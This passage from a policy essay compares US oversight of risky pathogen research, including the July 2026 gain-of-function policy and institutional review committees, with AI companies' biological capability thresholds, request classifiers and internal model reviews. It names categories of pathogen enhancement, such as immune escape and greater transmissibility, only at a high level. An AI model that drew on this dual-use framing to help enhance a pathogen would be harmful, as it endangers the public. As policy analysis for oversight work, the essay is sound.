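The July 2026 policy covers research that risks one of seven outcomes and also "could result in significant negative societal consequences". It has no list of agents. The seven outcomes follow, almost phrase for phrase, the categories that the NSABB adopted in 2007, which Grinbaum and Adomaitis reprint. The 2012 policy also took its seven effects from those categories.

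| Outcome | NSABB, 2007 | US policy, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More harm | Makes the agent's effects worse | The same, and names mirror organisms as an example |
| Weaker immunity | Disrupts immunity or a vaccine without a clinical or agricultural justification | The same, but with no exception for justified work |
| Resistance | Helps the agent to resist treatment or escape detection | The same |
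| Spread | Makes the agent more stable or easier to transmit or disperse | The same |
| Host range | Changes which hosts or tissues the agent infects | The same |
| Susceptible hosts | Makes a population easier to infect or harm | The same, and specifies humans, animals and plants |
| New or lost agents | Creates a new agent or brings back an eradicated or extinct one | Names only eradicated or extinct agents |

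(Mirror organisms are hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of the molecules that natural life uses.)

Dropping the list matters more than any of these edits. The U.S. government uses the criminal code's definition of "biological agent," which covers roughly any microbe or infectious material, or any part of one, that can harm a person, animal or plant, or spoil food, water or equipment. A common wheat fungus qualifies, and research on how it becomes resistant to fungicides could meet the outcome on resistance. Whether that research needs review therefore depends almost entirely on the test of societal consequences.

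The policy defines significant negative consequences loosely, as "substantially negative" effects on a critical system, such as public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. Its examples, which include an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals and trade losses in an important farm commodity, make the definition somewhat clearer. Effects in several sectors can add up. An information hazard can also count, so a finding might meet the definition even if the organism never leaves the laboratory.

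The most consequential distinction is between DGOF research, which is banned, and potential DGOF research, which goes through a review of about three months. Research is DGOF if it seeks or achieves one of the outcomes, or has a "substantial risk" of doing so, and potential DGOF if it "could potentially" lead to one. The policy defines neither phrase. It does define "has the potential" as a likelihood that experts in the field would consider more than trivial, which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. Scientists must therefore judge whether a proposal's risk is substantial or only more than trivial, without a numerical threshold for either.

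Some of the wording is stranger. Scientists must halt funded work that has not been through outside review if it "has the potential to meet the definition of potential DGOF research". Applicants for money to do potential DGOF research must submit a risk mitigation plan, but the definition of such a plan excludes plans for carrying out that research.

People on both sides of the older argument have criticized the policy. In August 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), the Society of Environmental Journalists' digest of a *Science* article, quoted Lipsitch as saying that the possible ways of implementing the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Gronvall thought the policy was meant to chill all research connected with infectious disease. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?*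 (2026) described a wider fear that the language would deter scientists from work the government never meant to stop. In May 2025, the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health had already reported that several experts called the executive order's wording vague and overly broad, though Lipsitch cautiously supported the order.

Lipsitch objects that nobody can tell how strict the new rules are. His view matters especially because he wants strict rules and had praised the 2024 policy for being specific.

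In the policy, the government explains dropping the list only as a move to "a risk-based approach". Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH director, came closer to giving a reason in a newspaper article quoted in Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*. One of the three principles he named was that all biomedical research must assess and monitor its risks, which a list of 15 agents would not require of most laboratories. The criticisms that Pannu and colleagues collected make a fuller case, but they apply only to lists, and a policy can be fairly precise without one. Category 2 of the 2024 policy applied to any starting pathogen, yet it named a particular danger, a human pandemic, while the new policy refers to society in general.

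Guidance may narrow the gap. The policy gave funding agencies 120 days to issue standards for review. But until reviewers have worked through some cases, a cautious scientist has good reason to avoid borderline work.

### Adapting the categories to AI

Grinbaum and Adomaitis proposed in 2023 that research on generative AI, including large language models, should count as DURC. They wrote a digital counterpart for each of the NSABB's seven categories. They compare the disruption of immunity to language models outpacing the tools people use to tell real content from fake. They compare a wider host range to the falling cost of building and using a model, which lets a wider range of people misuse one. The counterpart of a new pathogen is a new kind of harm, such as mass automated phishing.

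The categories can be rewritten to describe AI, but the rewritten versions would make a poor trigger for review. The original categories pick out an experiment by what it might do to a particular agent, whereas the rewritten ones describe what language models in general can do, so they apply to practically every project in the field. Grinbaum and Adomaitis conclude that the field as a whole qualifies for the label. They see much of the label's value as symbolic and political, a sign that governments take the technology seriously, and they don't want to prohibit the field.

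Earlier guidelines in biology asked scientists to consider scenarios that were "credible" or "plausible", and some that were "highly unlikely but still credible", across 14 categories of damage. Grinbaum and Adomaitis think this language suited regulators and lawyers better than biologists, and count it among the reasons the NSABB's recommendations made little lasting difference to science.

Pannu and colleagues kept closer to the original purpose by limiting themselves to biology. For each outcome in the 2024 policy, they identified what an AI model would have to be able to do to help bring it about, and they call these abilities dual-use capabilities of concern. For example, the policy covers experiments that could help a pathogen escape existing immunity, and the matching capability is designing genetic material or proteins that would have that effect. When they wrote, scientists had fully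 demonstrated only one capability on their list, which concerned viruses that evade immunity.

They recommend testing for such capabilities without tying the tests to particular pathogens. They would start with the capabilities that match Category 2, because a disease that spreads by itself can do far more damage than a toxin. They admit that their descriptions are generic. Someone still has to turn each description into a test, set a threshold in advance and decide what happens when a model exceeds it.

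A model can be tested only after it has been trained, when the developer has already spent the money and may be preparing to publish. Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, therefore propose starting the review before training, much as the Fink report proposed starting it before the experiment. They would review a model if it is reasonably expected to have a capability of concern or if the developer plans to train it on sensitive pathogen data.

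The first trigger suits specialised models, since their makers usually know what they are for. Researchers built EVEScape, for instance, to predict which mutations would let a virus escape the immune system. The first trigger suits broad "foundation" models less well, because nobody can be sure in advance what they will learn to do. The data trigger helps with those because a developer can check a dataset against a classification with less guesswork, though it is a rougher guide to danger. Hanke and colleagues want to catch every model that would pose a substantial risk without delaying the majority, which pose none. No one has yet tried the two triggers on enough real proposals to tell how close they come to that goal.

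### Capability thresholds at AI companies

Companies that build general-purpose models have written their own triggers for review. A capability threshold works like an outcome test, but it applies to a model's abilities, and the developer decides when a model has reached it.

Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known weapon and use it with potentially catastrophic results.

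The higher threshold concerns new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds, for the whole process from design to use. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, and compares what that team could do with the model to what it could have done with the best AI of 2023.

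Anthropic adopted that wording after trouble with an earlier version, which asked whether a model could "significantly help" a threat actor such as a moderately funded team with expert support. In April 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview acknowledged that, read very literally, this would cover Mythos and many other models, since they make almost anyone more productive. The company said it had meant much greater help, comparable to having a world-leading expert always on hand, and concluded that Mythos did not provide it. Anthropic (2026) revised the threshold on 26 May, according to the version history on the policy's web page.

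The company called the revision a clarification in a later system card, quoted in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms. Yet the current text differs from the April version in two ways. The model must now replace a specialist, which is harder than helping a team, and this narrows a threshold that covered too much. But the weapon need only match COVID-19 in its consequences, where the earlier threshold required damage "far beyond" it, and this could bring in models that the earlier wording would have excluded.

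Anthropic also changed what happens when a model reaches a threshold. Its earlier rule, in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, was binary. The company could release a model if it was far enough below the relevant threshold, or if it had passed the threshold and a stronger set of safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, was in place. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had promised since the first version of the policy to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

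The February 2026 rewrite kept the thresholds but stopped assigning models to safety levels. Anthropic must still say whether a model has crossed a threshold, but it puts more weight on an overall assessment of risk. It recommends that any developer in the industry whose model reaches a threshold make "a strong argument" that the model won't make catastrophe significantly more likely. The company's reason is that nobody can yet specify in advance which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold. For example, Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether Mythos had passed even the lower threshold, and applied the safeguards anyway.

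This resembles the government's move from a list to a risk-based approach a few months later, and it has a similar drawback. Anthropic acknowledges that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's. A binary rule at least lets an outsider see when a company has broken it.

An early version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, quoted by Pannu and colleagues, had four levels, from low to critical. In April 2025 OpenAI reduced them to two, high and critical. A model is rated high if it could give people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It is rated critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or if it could use connected equipment to finish engineering a threat without human intervention. The levels are divided in roughly the same way as Anthropic's, by whether the weapon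 is known or new and whether the user is a beginner or an expert.

In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a study led from Amazon, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) point out that developers share the idea of thresholds but apply it in very different ways. ("CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) They define a non-expert in biology as someone who has passed at least one relevant college course but has not finished a degree in the subject. A biology graduate could therefore count as a person with basic training under Anthropic's lower threshold but know too much to take part in Amazon's study. Amazon's researchers count attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties and compare the model with public tools such as a search engine. Because of such differences, the same model could cross one company's threshold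 and stay below another's, even if both companies agreed on how to measure its abilities.

Once a company decides that a model needs safeguards, a second trigger operates on each request. Anthropic uses classifiers, smaller programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers, and these can also flag harmless requests. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the company had cut the number of biology requests it blocked on that model by about 85% to reduce false alarms. It still barred dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Like a list, blocking by field is easy to apply, but it treats a vaccine researcher and an attacker alike.

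### A model that designs viral proteins

Suppose a university group with a federal grant wants to train a model that designs viral proteins. The group will do no laboratory work. It hopes to help vaccine makers anticipate how a virus might change, but someone else could use the designs to make a virus more dangerous.

| Trigger | Would it catch the model? |
|---|---|
| List of 2012 | Probably not, because the project handles no listed agent |
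| Tiers of 2024 | Only through voluntary review, if the model directly enabled the design of an enhanced pandemic pathogen or a new agent or toxin |
| Outcome test of July 2026 | Not while the work stays on the computer, unless an entity of concern is involved |
| Grinbaum and Adomaitis's categories | Yes, along with other generative AI |
| Capabilities of concern | Yes, if the designs could, for example, help a virus to escape immunity or infect new hosts |
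| Hanke and colleagues' triggers | Yes, if the group expects such a capability or trains on sensitive pathogen data |
| A company's threshold | No, since the group isn't bound by any company's policy |

The July 2026 policy explicitly exempts purely computational work from its ban, including building models and using them to design new agents, unless an "entity of concern" takes part. That exception covers research in a country of concern, and research outside the United States by an institution or person of concern. The government is to publish a list of these countries, institutions and people. The rules on DGOF apply once a proposal includes plans to use the computational results to create or modify an agent. If the same group applied for a second grant to make one of its viruses, it would have to check that proposal against the definitions.

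Waiting until then is defensible because a design on a computer can't infect anyone, most biological models pose no substantial risk, and the laboratory work gives reviewers another chance to step in. The argument is weaker if the group publishes its designs or posts the model's weights, because the laboratory work may then be done by someone outside the group who has no federal grant. The policy counts information hazards among the harms that can make research dangerous, but its ban doesn't cover a file of dangerous designs.

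For now, the White House science office is to convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where biology and AI meet. Others would have the check happen when someone orders DNA. According to Nextgov, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, along with other executives and scientists, asked lawmakers in June 2026 to require screening and record-keeping for such orders.

A general-purpose model with the same skill would fall under its company's own thresholds, though perhaps not because of that skill. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos was the first model to nearly match leading experts at modelling and designing biological sequences. Anthropic still judged that it had not reached the threshold for new weapons, because it was weak at open-ended scientific reasoning and at telling workable plans from unworkable ones. That threshold covers the whole process of developing a weapon, and designing a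 sequence is one step in it. Anthropic put classifiers on Mythos because of the lower threshold, which covers known weapons.

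## Review inside the institution

In the United States, a scientist planning risky biology research first assesses the project herself. If she thinks it may be dangerous, a committee at her university examines it with her, and an official certifies the application. The government first required these committees in 2015 and rewrote their duties in July 2026. AI companies also have internal reviewers, who work under different pressures.

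### The scientist, the committee and the official

When the lead scientist compares her proposal with the 2026 definitions, the U.S. government wants her to consider the information the work might produce as well as its physical dangers, and to keep checking throughout the project.

The policy calls the five-member committee an institutional review entity. Its members must know enough life science to judge the project, and the institution must make sure none of them has a conflict of interest. The policy also encourages the institution to include local residents and members of its biosafety committee.

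The committee has less power than its name suggests, because it writes its assessment jointly with the scientist and the outside board makes the final recommendation. The scientist therefore helps write the document that others use to judge her application. This is sensible because she knows the experiment best, but it makes the committee partly an adviser to the person it is reviewing.

The committee's yearly check of a funded project also covers whether the risk mitigation plan still fits the work, and the agency must approve any changes to the plan. If the work turns out to be DGOF research, the scientist must stop immediately and tell the committee, the agency and the institution's contact official within 24 hours.

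That official has the most exposed position. He or she must certify that every application for federal funding is accurate and truthful, which at a large university means vouching for many other people's science. The policy says the government will monitor compliance "under penalty of law". The institution must also attest that it has evaluated each life-science proposal and that the scientist gave the right answer.

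### What changed between 2014 and 2026

The earlier duties come from the U.S. Government's *Policy for Institutional Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research of Concern* (2014), which took effect a year after its release.

| | 2014 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| What sends a project to the committee | Work with any of 15 listed agents and toxins | The scientist's view that it may be DGOF or potential DGOF research |
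| The committee's main task | To decide whether the project is DURC | To analyse risks and benefits with the scientist, for others to decide |
| Conflicts of interest | Members step aside if they work on the project or have a direct financial interest in it | Members may have no conflict of interest with research they review |
| Timing | Report to the agency within 30 days of the review; draft plan within 90 days of a finding of DURC | First analysis before the application; full assessment before outside review |
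| Contact official | Answers questions and deals with the agency | Also certifies every application |
| Appeal by the scientist | Required | No provision |
| Time to prepare | 12 months | 180 days |

The change in the first row matters most. Under the 2014 policy, a scientist who worked with a listed agent had to notify the committee whether or not she saw any danger, and the committee then checked her reasoning. Under the new policy, a scientist who sees no danger does not have to notify the committee unless her institution requires it. The contact official and the funding agency check her assessment, and the outside board may audit up to a quarter of such assessments each year, but the specialists closest to her work may never see the proposal.

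The government had considered a broader trigger for review before. *Notice Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014), from the White House science office (OSTP), reports that one commenter suggested dropping the list of agents and reviewing any research that might have one of the seven effects. The office kept the list because this kind of review would be new to many institutions. Because some commenters had been confused about who is responsible for compliance, it also clarified that the institution is, not its committee.

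Institutions now have no list to work from and half as much time to prepare. Funding agencies were to issue guidance within 120 days, by mid-November 2026, and institutions must have a committee, an official and annual training in place by mid-January 2027. Even if the guidance arrives on time, they will have about two months to act on it. The policy is also inconsistent about who needs a committee. One passage requires one at institutions whose federally funded research could be DGOF, while another requires one at every institution that receives any federal money for life sciences. A small college with one grant for plant research could reasonably conclude either that it needs a committee or that it doesn't.

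### How well the committees have worked

Since 2015, institutions have had to tell funding agencies about every project that combined a listed agent with a listed effect, and whether their review committee judged it to be DURC. The agencies should therefore be able to count how many projects were reviewed and how many were judged to be DURC, but published figures are hard to find. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, a 2014 article, reported that little had been said publicly about how such assessments were done. More recent work mentions only anecdotal reports that committees approve nearly everything. That could mean that the projects are safe, that committees fix them before approving them, or that committee members are reluctant to object.

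Most of what outsiders know about institutional review comes from asking the people involved. In *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps*, Gillum, Tran and colleagues (2024) surveyed biosafety professionals in spring 2024 and received at least partial answers from 520 people working in the United States. When asked whether their workplace did research covered by the DURC policy, 126 said yes, 231 said no and 50 did not know. On average, respondents rated the policy 2.80 out of 5 for reducing risk.

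University staff complained particularly about money, rating the financial support for DURC oversight at 2.13 out of 5, compared with 2.87 for the legally binding programme that controls who may hold dangerous pathogens. Staffing also seemed to matter. Only 20% of respondents from one-person biosafety teams said that their institution reviewed experiments beyond those the policy covered, compared with 56% from teams of five or more. The survey collected opinions from people who run the system, and about half of those invited didn't reply, so it is better evidence of the strain on reviewers than of the danger they prevent.

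### The Reno workshop

Gillum and colleagues learned more about the reasons for that strain at a workshop at the University of Nevada, Reno, on 10 and 11 October 2024. The 45 participants came from universities, medical research institutes and federal laboratories. Most were biosafety officers, committee chairs or compliance managers, and some were lead researchers. They discussed the two-category policy of May 2024, which was due to take effect the following spring, in 16 sessions of randomly assigned small groups and two sessions of the whole group. The organisers promised not to identify anyone, recorded the sessions, and sorted more than 200,000 words of transcript by theme.

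Most participants supported the policy's aims but could not tell what it required of them. One asked how anyone could define "directly" or "reasonably". Another pointed out that campus researchers constantly change which hosts a microbe can infect, usually in ordinary laboratory bacteria, and that reviewing every case would be a great deal of work. A participant in a third group asked what a risk mitigation plan was. It might mean using a different organism, limiting who could read the results or not doing the research at all, and nobody knew who would judge whether a plan was good enough.

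Participants had hoped the funding agencies would explain how they would apply the policy, but seven months before the start date they had not done so. One university had paused its preparations until they did. A participant from another university had about 200 existing projects and didn't know whether all of them needed a new review. The government had added duties but no money for the staff to carry them out. Participants expected institutions to interpret the same rules differently, and one predicted that researchers would become "wordsmiths" who could describe a project so that it escaped review.

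The organisers used purposive sampling, inviting people through professional networks and choosing them for variety. This works well for collecting the range of problems that practitioners see, but not for measuring how common each problem is. People with grievances may also have been keener to attend. Members of the research team, including two of the paper's authors, moderated the small groups. The participants were predicting how a policy would work before any committee had used it, so their comments can't show how well reviews under it would have gone.

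The 2026 policy deals with a few of the complaints. It gives examples of what a risk mitigation plan can contain, such as tighter access to laboratories, and defines what it means for research to "have the potential" for a bad outcome. But it provides no money for the extra work, and the government again published the rules before the guidance.

### Would two committees agree?

The participants' fear of uneven decisions has some experimental support. In *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025) had 18 experienced reviewers and 49 students assess real projects from iGEM, an international competition in which student teams engineer organisms. Each reviewer used questions adapted from the government's guide, rated a project's risk from 1 to 5, and said which of eight precautions the team should take. Between 8 and 11 of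 the experts assessed each of the four projects.

For two of the projects, the experts' ratings covered four of the five points on the scale. Two experts picked at random agreed on only about five of the eight precautions. The experts differed among themselves as much as the students did. The experts' estimates of how much of today's synthetic biology could be dual-use research of concern (DURC) ranged from 3% to 100%.

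Some experts wanted to stop projects that most of their colleagues would have allowed. Two of the eight who gave an opinion would have stopped a project that used insects to carry a protective virus to crops. If a quarter of all reviewers hold that view, a randomly chosen committee of five has a (3/4)⁵, or about 24%, chance of including none of them. One expert in eight would have stopped a project to make psilocybin, a psychedelic drug, in bacteria, and at that rate the chance rises to about 51%. Similar universities could therefore reach different decisions depending on who is on their committees. A group that begins in agreement also tends to become more confident as it talks.

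Greene and colleagues tested individuals, though, whereas a real committee would discuss the project and could question the scientist. They also picked borderline projects that federal rules would not have required anyone to review. Both choices probably made reviewers seem to disagree more than they do in ordinary practice. One of their suggestions, which takes almost no effort, is that each member form a view privately and that everyone share their views before the discussion starts.

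Differences between committees are not always a fault. *IRB practices and policies regarding the secondary research use of biospecimens*, a survey of the boards that protect human subjects at major American medical centres, found that the boards assessed the risks of research on stored tissue in different ways, but does not treat this variation as inherently a problem. The people at risk in that kind of research are mostly the donors, whereas an engineered organism could harm people far from the university that approved it. This makes it harder to defend standards that differ between universities.

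### AI research at universities and conferences

AI research at a university often has no equivalent committee. The boards that review studies on people exist to protect the participants, and under federal rules they should not consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. Stanford created its Ethics and Society Review in 2020 to cover some of the risks these boards leave out. Researchers who want a grant from the university's institute for human-centred AI must describe the risks their project poses to society and how they would reduce them. A panel of faculty from several disciplines responds, and the institute releases the money only after the researchers complete the process.

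Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, who designed the scheme, reported on its first 41 proposals in *Ethics and Society Review* (2021). The panel's most common concerns were harm to minority groups, failure to involve the people affected, dual use and unrepresentative data. Of the researchers who answered a survey or interview, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. These figures are encouraging but not strong evidence, because the designers were assessing their own scheme by asking people who had just received grants through it. One clear advantage over the 2026 biology policy is that the panel sees every proposal in the programme, including those from researchers who see no danger in their work. But the scheme covers only the grant programmes that adopt it.

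NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, relied on authors instead. In 2020 it required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, good and bad. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) reports that a sample of these statements varied widely in how specific they were, how much uncertainty they expressed and how they balanced benefit against harm. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2022) collects the statements from all the accepted papers and concludes that authors need better incentives and clearer guidance. In Reno, biosafety officers made a similar point about guidance.

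In 2021 the conference replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist, on which authors state, among other things, whether they have discussed possible harm to society. They may answer no and explain why, and that answer alone is not normally a reason to reject the paper. A checklist is easier to complete and compare than a written statement, but it probably prompts less thought. Authors complete either one after the research is finished, the same late stage that caused so much trouble for biology journals.

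### Who decides at Anthropic and OpenAI

The largest AI models come from companies, where the reviewers and the people who make the final decision usually work for the same employer. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025, staff tested a model and reported whether it had reached a capability threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who made sure the company followed the policy, then made the final determination and settled any questions about release. The officer also interpreted the policy where it was unclear and received reports of possible breaches.

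Since the February 2026 rewrite, this work has centred on Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes regularly and which cover several models at once. If the company releases a model significantly more capable than those in the last report, it must publicly explain how the new model changes the analysis. It says it generally prepares these updates by the same internal process as the full reports.

OpenAI separates advice from decisions more clearly. Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the company's leadership appoints an internal Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the evidence about a model's abilities and safeguards and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the decision and can accept remaining risks. A safety committee of the board of directors can examine that decision, and the board can reverse it.

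OpenAI's advisory group is the nearest counterpart to a university's review committee, since both assess a project and neither makes the final decision. But the university committee sends its findings to a government agency with no stake in the university's success, while OpenAI's group sends them to the company's chief executive.

### A colleague's grant and a company's main product

Reviewers in both settings have reasons to be lenient. Members of a university committee judge people they know, some of whom may later judge them, and Harris warned that members may fear retaliation. Gillum and colleagues cite research by Basbug, Cavicchi and Silbey, who found that high-status scientists often resist safety requirements. The university also wants the grant money, but it has many other grants, and changing or refusing one project rarely threatens its finances.

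An AI company depends much more heavily on its next model. It has already paid for the training, and while it holds the model back, a competitor may release something similar and take its customers. The executives who decide whether the model is safe enough also answer to investors for the cost of delay.

In 2014 a U.S. Government rule on conflicts of interest required review committee members to step aside if they had a direct financial interest in a project. The same rule would disqualify most of an AI company's staff, because employees commonly hold shares whose value depends on the company's models. A company could protect its reviewers in other ways, for example by fixing their terms in advance or letting them report directly to the board, but it could hardly meet the standard set for universities in biology.

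OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. This makes some sense, since one company's restraint achieves less if the danger is already available elsewhere, but it also means that the least careful competitor can influence how careful the others are. The 2026 biology policy has no similar clause for universities.

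The survey of biosafety professionals offers a little evidence about commercial pressure. Of the 44 respondents from for-profit institutions, 12 (27%) said that their workplace reviewed experiments beyond those the DURC policy covered, compared with 46% of respondents at public institutions and 52% at private non-profit ones. But the for-profit sample is small, and the companies may have had fewer experiments that needed additional review.

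Self-review has critics even where there is no commercial product at stake. In Germany, the national academy of sciences and the German Research Foundation proposed that research ethics committees should also assess dual-use research of concern, while the German Ethics Council recommended a national law. *The dual use of research ethics committees* (Salloch, 2018) argues that scientists' self-governance is not enough to protect the public from misuse.

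### What only insiders can do

Defenders of internal review reply that outsiders would understand the work less well and hear about problems too late. In 2014 OSTP justified making universities responsible for internal review by saying that they know best what research their own laboratories do.

The argument about timing is stronger for AI, because a model can do damage before anyone outside the company has used it. While Anthropic was training Claude Mythos Preview, early signs suggested that it would be unusually capable. For the first time, the company held a 24-hour internal review before giving staff wide access to an early version, to gain assurance that the model would not damage the company's systems. An outside reviewer would have needed access to an unfinished model and a team ready to start at once. But a day is very little time to examine a new model, and Anthropic later reported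 problems in its safety processes that it found only after staff had begun using the model.

Insiders may also lack important knowledge about threats. One participant in Reno, who had served on an intelligence panel, said that the threat behind the 2024 policy was real but very hard to explain outside a classified setting. A biosafety officer can know an experiment thoroughly but have little idea who might want to misuse it. AI companies have some advantage because they can see what people ask their models to do, but they too may know little about a hostile government's plans.

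The case for insiders is a good reason to have them run the tests and write the assessment, but a weaker one for letting them make the final decision. American biology policy already separates these roles by requiring the committee that knows the project best to refer it to people outside the institution. Anthropic's leaders chose, out of caution, not to offer Mythos to the general public, but they could have released it under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy.

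## Weighing risks against benefits

The risk-benefit assessment that a scientist writes with her committee usually follows a template, a list of questions about what could go wrong and what good the work might do. American officials have issued several templates since 2007, and most of the questions have stayed the same. Answering each question is manageable, but combining the answers is much harder, because reviewers have to weigh a vaccine that may arrive in ten years against an attack or accident that may never happen. AI developers have to make the same comparison before they release a model.

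### The questions on the form

Reviewers who follow the NSABB's *Responsible Communication of Life Sciences Research with Dual Use Potential*, a set of tools from the board's 2007 framework, first decide whether the research could yield information that someone could deliberately misuse. If they see no threat, they stop. Otherwise they weigh the possible harm and its likelihood against the benefits of the work. If the risks are greater, they consider changing or ending the project, and if not, they choose precautions.

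The board wrote a separate list of options for communicating results, covering their content, timing and distribution. One option is to wait to share them until a clearly defined endpoint, roughly as the California scientists did when they held back their toxin sequence until a treatment existed.

NIH's *Tools for the Identification, Assessment, Management, and Responsible Communication* (2014) gave university committees a longer version. Its questions about risk include hints about which answers should worry a reviewer.

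| What reviewers consider | More worrying | Less worrying |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | The work adds new information or combines old information in a new way | The information is already widely available |
| Access | Anyone will be able to see the results | The results will stay in the laboratory |
| Other organisms | The results also apply to more common organisms | The results apply only to the agent under study |
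| Skill and equipment | Misuse would take little of either | Misuse would be expensive or need great skill |
| Directness | Someone could misuse the results as they stand | Misuse would need further scientific advances |
| Timing | Misuse is possible soon | Misuse is a distant prospect |
| Consequences | Severe harm, or harm to many parts of society | Minor harm |
| Countermeasures | None exist, or people could not get them quickly | Drugs, vaccines or other defences are at hand |

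Reviewers then assess the benefits by asking what problem the research might solve, who would use the results, and how widely and how soon those results would apply. Finally, they weigh the benefits against the risks, considering whether the information would help defenders more readily than attackers, who would gain, who would bear the risk, and whether that division is fair.

There is no rule for combining the answers. NIH explained that "weighing" suggests people can put numbers on risks and benefits and measure both in the same units, which they rarely can. It recommended phrases such as "highly likely" instead of percentages, and a discussion among people with different backgrounds. This avoids false precision, but two committees could agree on every line of the table and still reach opposite decisions.

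The guide also slightly favours approval. NIH told committees that the aim was to promote responsible research, not to restrict it, and that they could find a suitable risk mitigation plan for the vast majority of DURC. NIH also acknowledged that committee members may be more used to judging the benefits of research than its risks. It didn't expect them to know much about national security, so they could judge how hard misuse would be but not whether anyone was likely to try it.

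Both lists deal with deliberate misuse and leave accidents to ordinary laboratory safety rules. For pathogens that might cause a pandemic, the federal guidance of 2024 required committees to consider accidental exposure as well as misuse, along with how far the pathogen could spread, how much immunity people already had and what treatments existed. The funding agency then had to decide, still without a formula, whether the potential benefits justified the potential risks.

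### Two rounds of weighing in the 2026 policy

Under the July 2026 U.S. policy, scientists and committees weigh a project's risks and benefits twice, first in an initial analysis and then in a full assessment once an agency is considering funding it. This spares them from fully assessing proposals that would have failed on scientific grounds anyway. The initial analysis must examine possible negative consequences for society, but the government doesn't explain how its content should differ from that of the full assessment. The government left review standards to the funding agencies' guidance and told the outside board to write its own criteria.

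Reviewers now receive the full assessment together with the risk mitigation plan. In the 2014 guide, drafting the plan was the last step, after weighing the risks against the benefits. Having the plan lets reviewers judge the project as the scientists would carry it out, with precautions in place, which is more useful than judging it without them. However, an optimistic plan can make a dangerous project look safe.

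The policy contains one explicit test of benefit against risk. Agency heads can request a faster review, to be finished within 30 days, if the potential benefits exceed the potential risks and the project either responds to a declared emergency or is critical to national security. They must therefore decide that the benefits exceed the risks before the board, whose review is meant to weigh the two, has given its opinion.

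### Gryphon's thousand pages

The most thorough attempt to fill in such a form with evidence came during the funding pause that began in October 2014. According to the NSABB's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), NIH hired the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific to assess the risks and benefits of gain-of-function studies and commissioned a separate ethical analysis.

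The study took eight months and covered modified strains of influenza and of the coronaviruses. *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016), the study leader's presentation to the board, divided it into three parts: a numerical estimate of the risk of accidents, a partly numerical analysis of theft and deliberate misuse, and a separate assessment of the benefits. Throughout, the firm estimated how much a modification changed the risk compared with research on the natural virus.

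This comparison avoided a serious gap in the data. Gryphon found that nobody knew enough about human error in biology laboratories to predict how often accidents would infect someone. But if the accident rate is the same for a natural strain and its modified version, it cancels out when one risk is divided by the other. Gryphon could therefore identify which modifications increased the risk without knowing the absolute risk.

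In its final report of April 2016, Gryphon found that some modifications added much more risk than others. Changes that would make a coronavirus spread more easily between people, or let a seasonal flu virus escape the immunity people already have, were among those that added the most. Many others added little. The clearest benefits came from fairly ordinary work, such as adapting coronaviruses to mice so that researchers could test treatments, and making flu vaccine strains grow better. The NSABB later concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function studies carried risks serious enough to need extra oversight.

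Gryphon didn't quantify the benefits, so its risk estimates couldn't be subtracted from them. The comparative method also left out the figure the public most wanted, the chance that such research would start a pandemic. That figure matters because a tenfold increase in risk may be acceptable if the original risk is tiny but probably isn't if it is moderate.

The report was also hard to check. Klotz, a science fellow at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, had less than a month to comment on a draft of about a thousand pages. He thought it nearly impossible for anyone to follow the whole analysis in detail in that time, so *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* (Klotz, 2015) covers only the chapter on accidents. A university committee could not produce a comparable report for a single grant application.

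### A gap of several million

Other scientists did try to estimate the absolute risk. In 2014 Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist, published a calculation in the journal *mBio* for work on flu viruses modified to spread between mammals. They multiplied the chance that a laboratory worker becomes infected by the chance that the infection spreads out of control:

*chance of a pandemic = chance of an infection × chance that it spreads*

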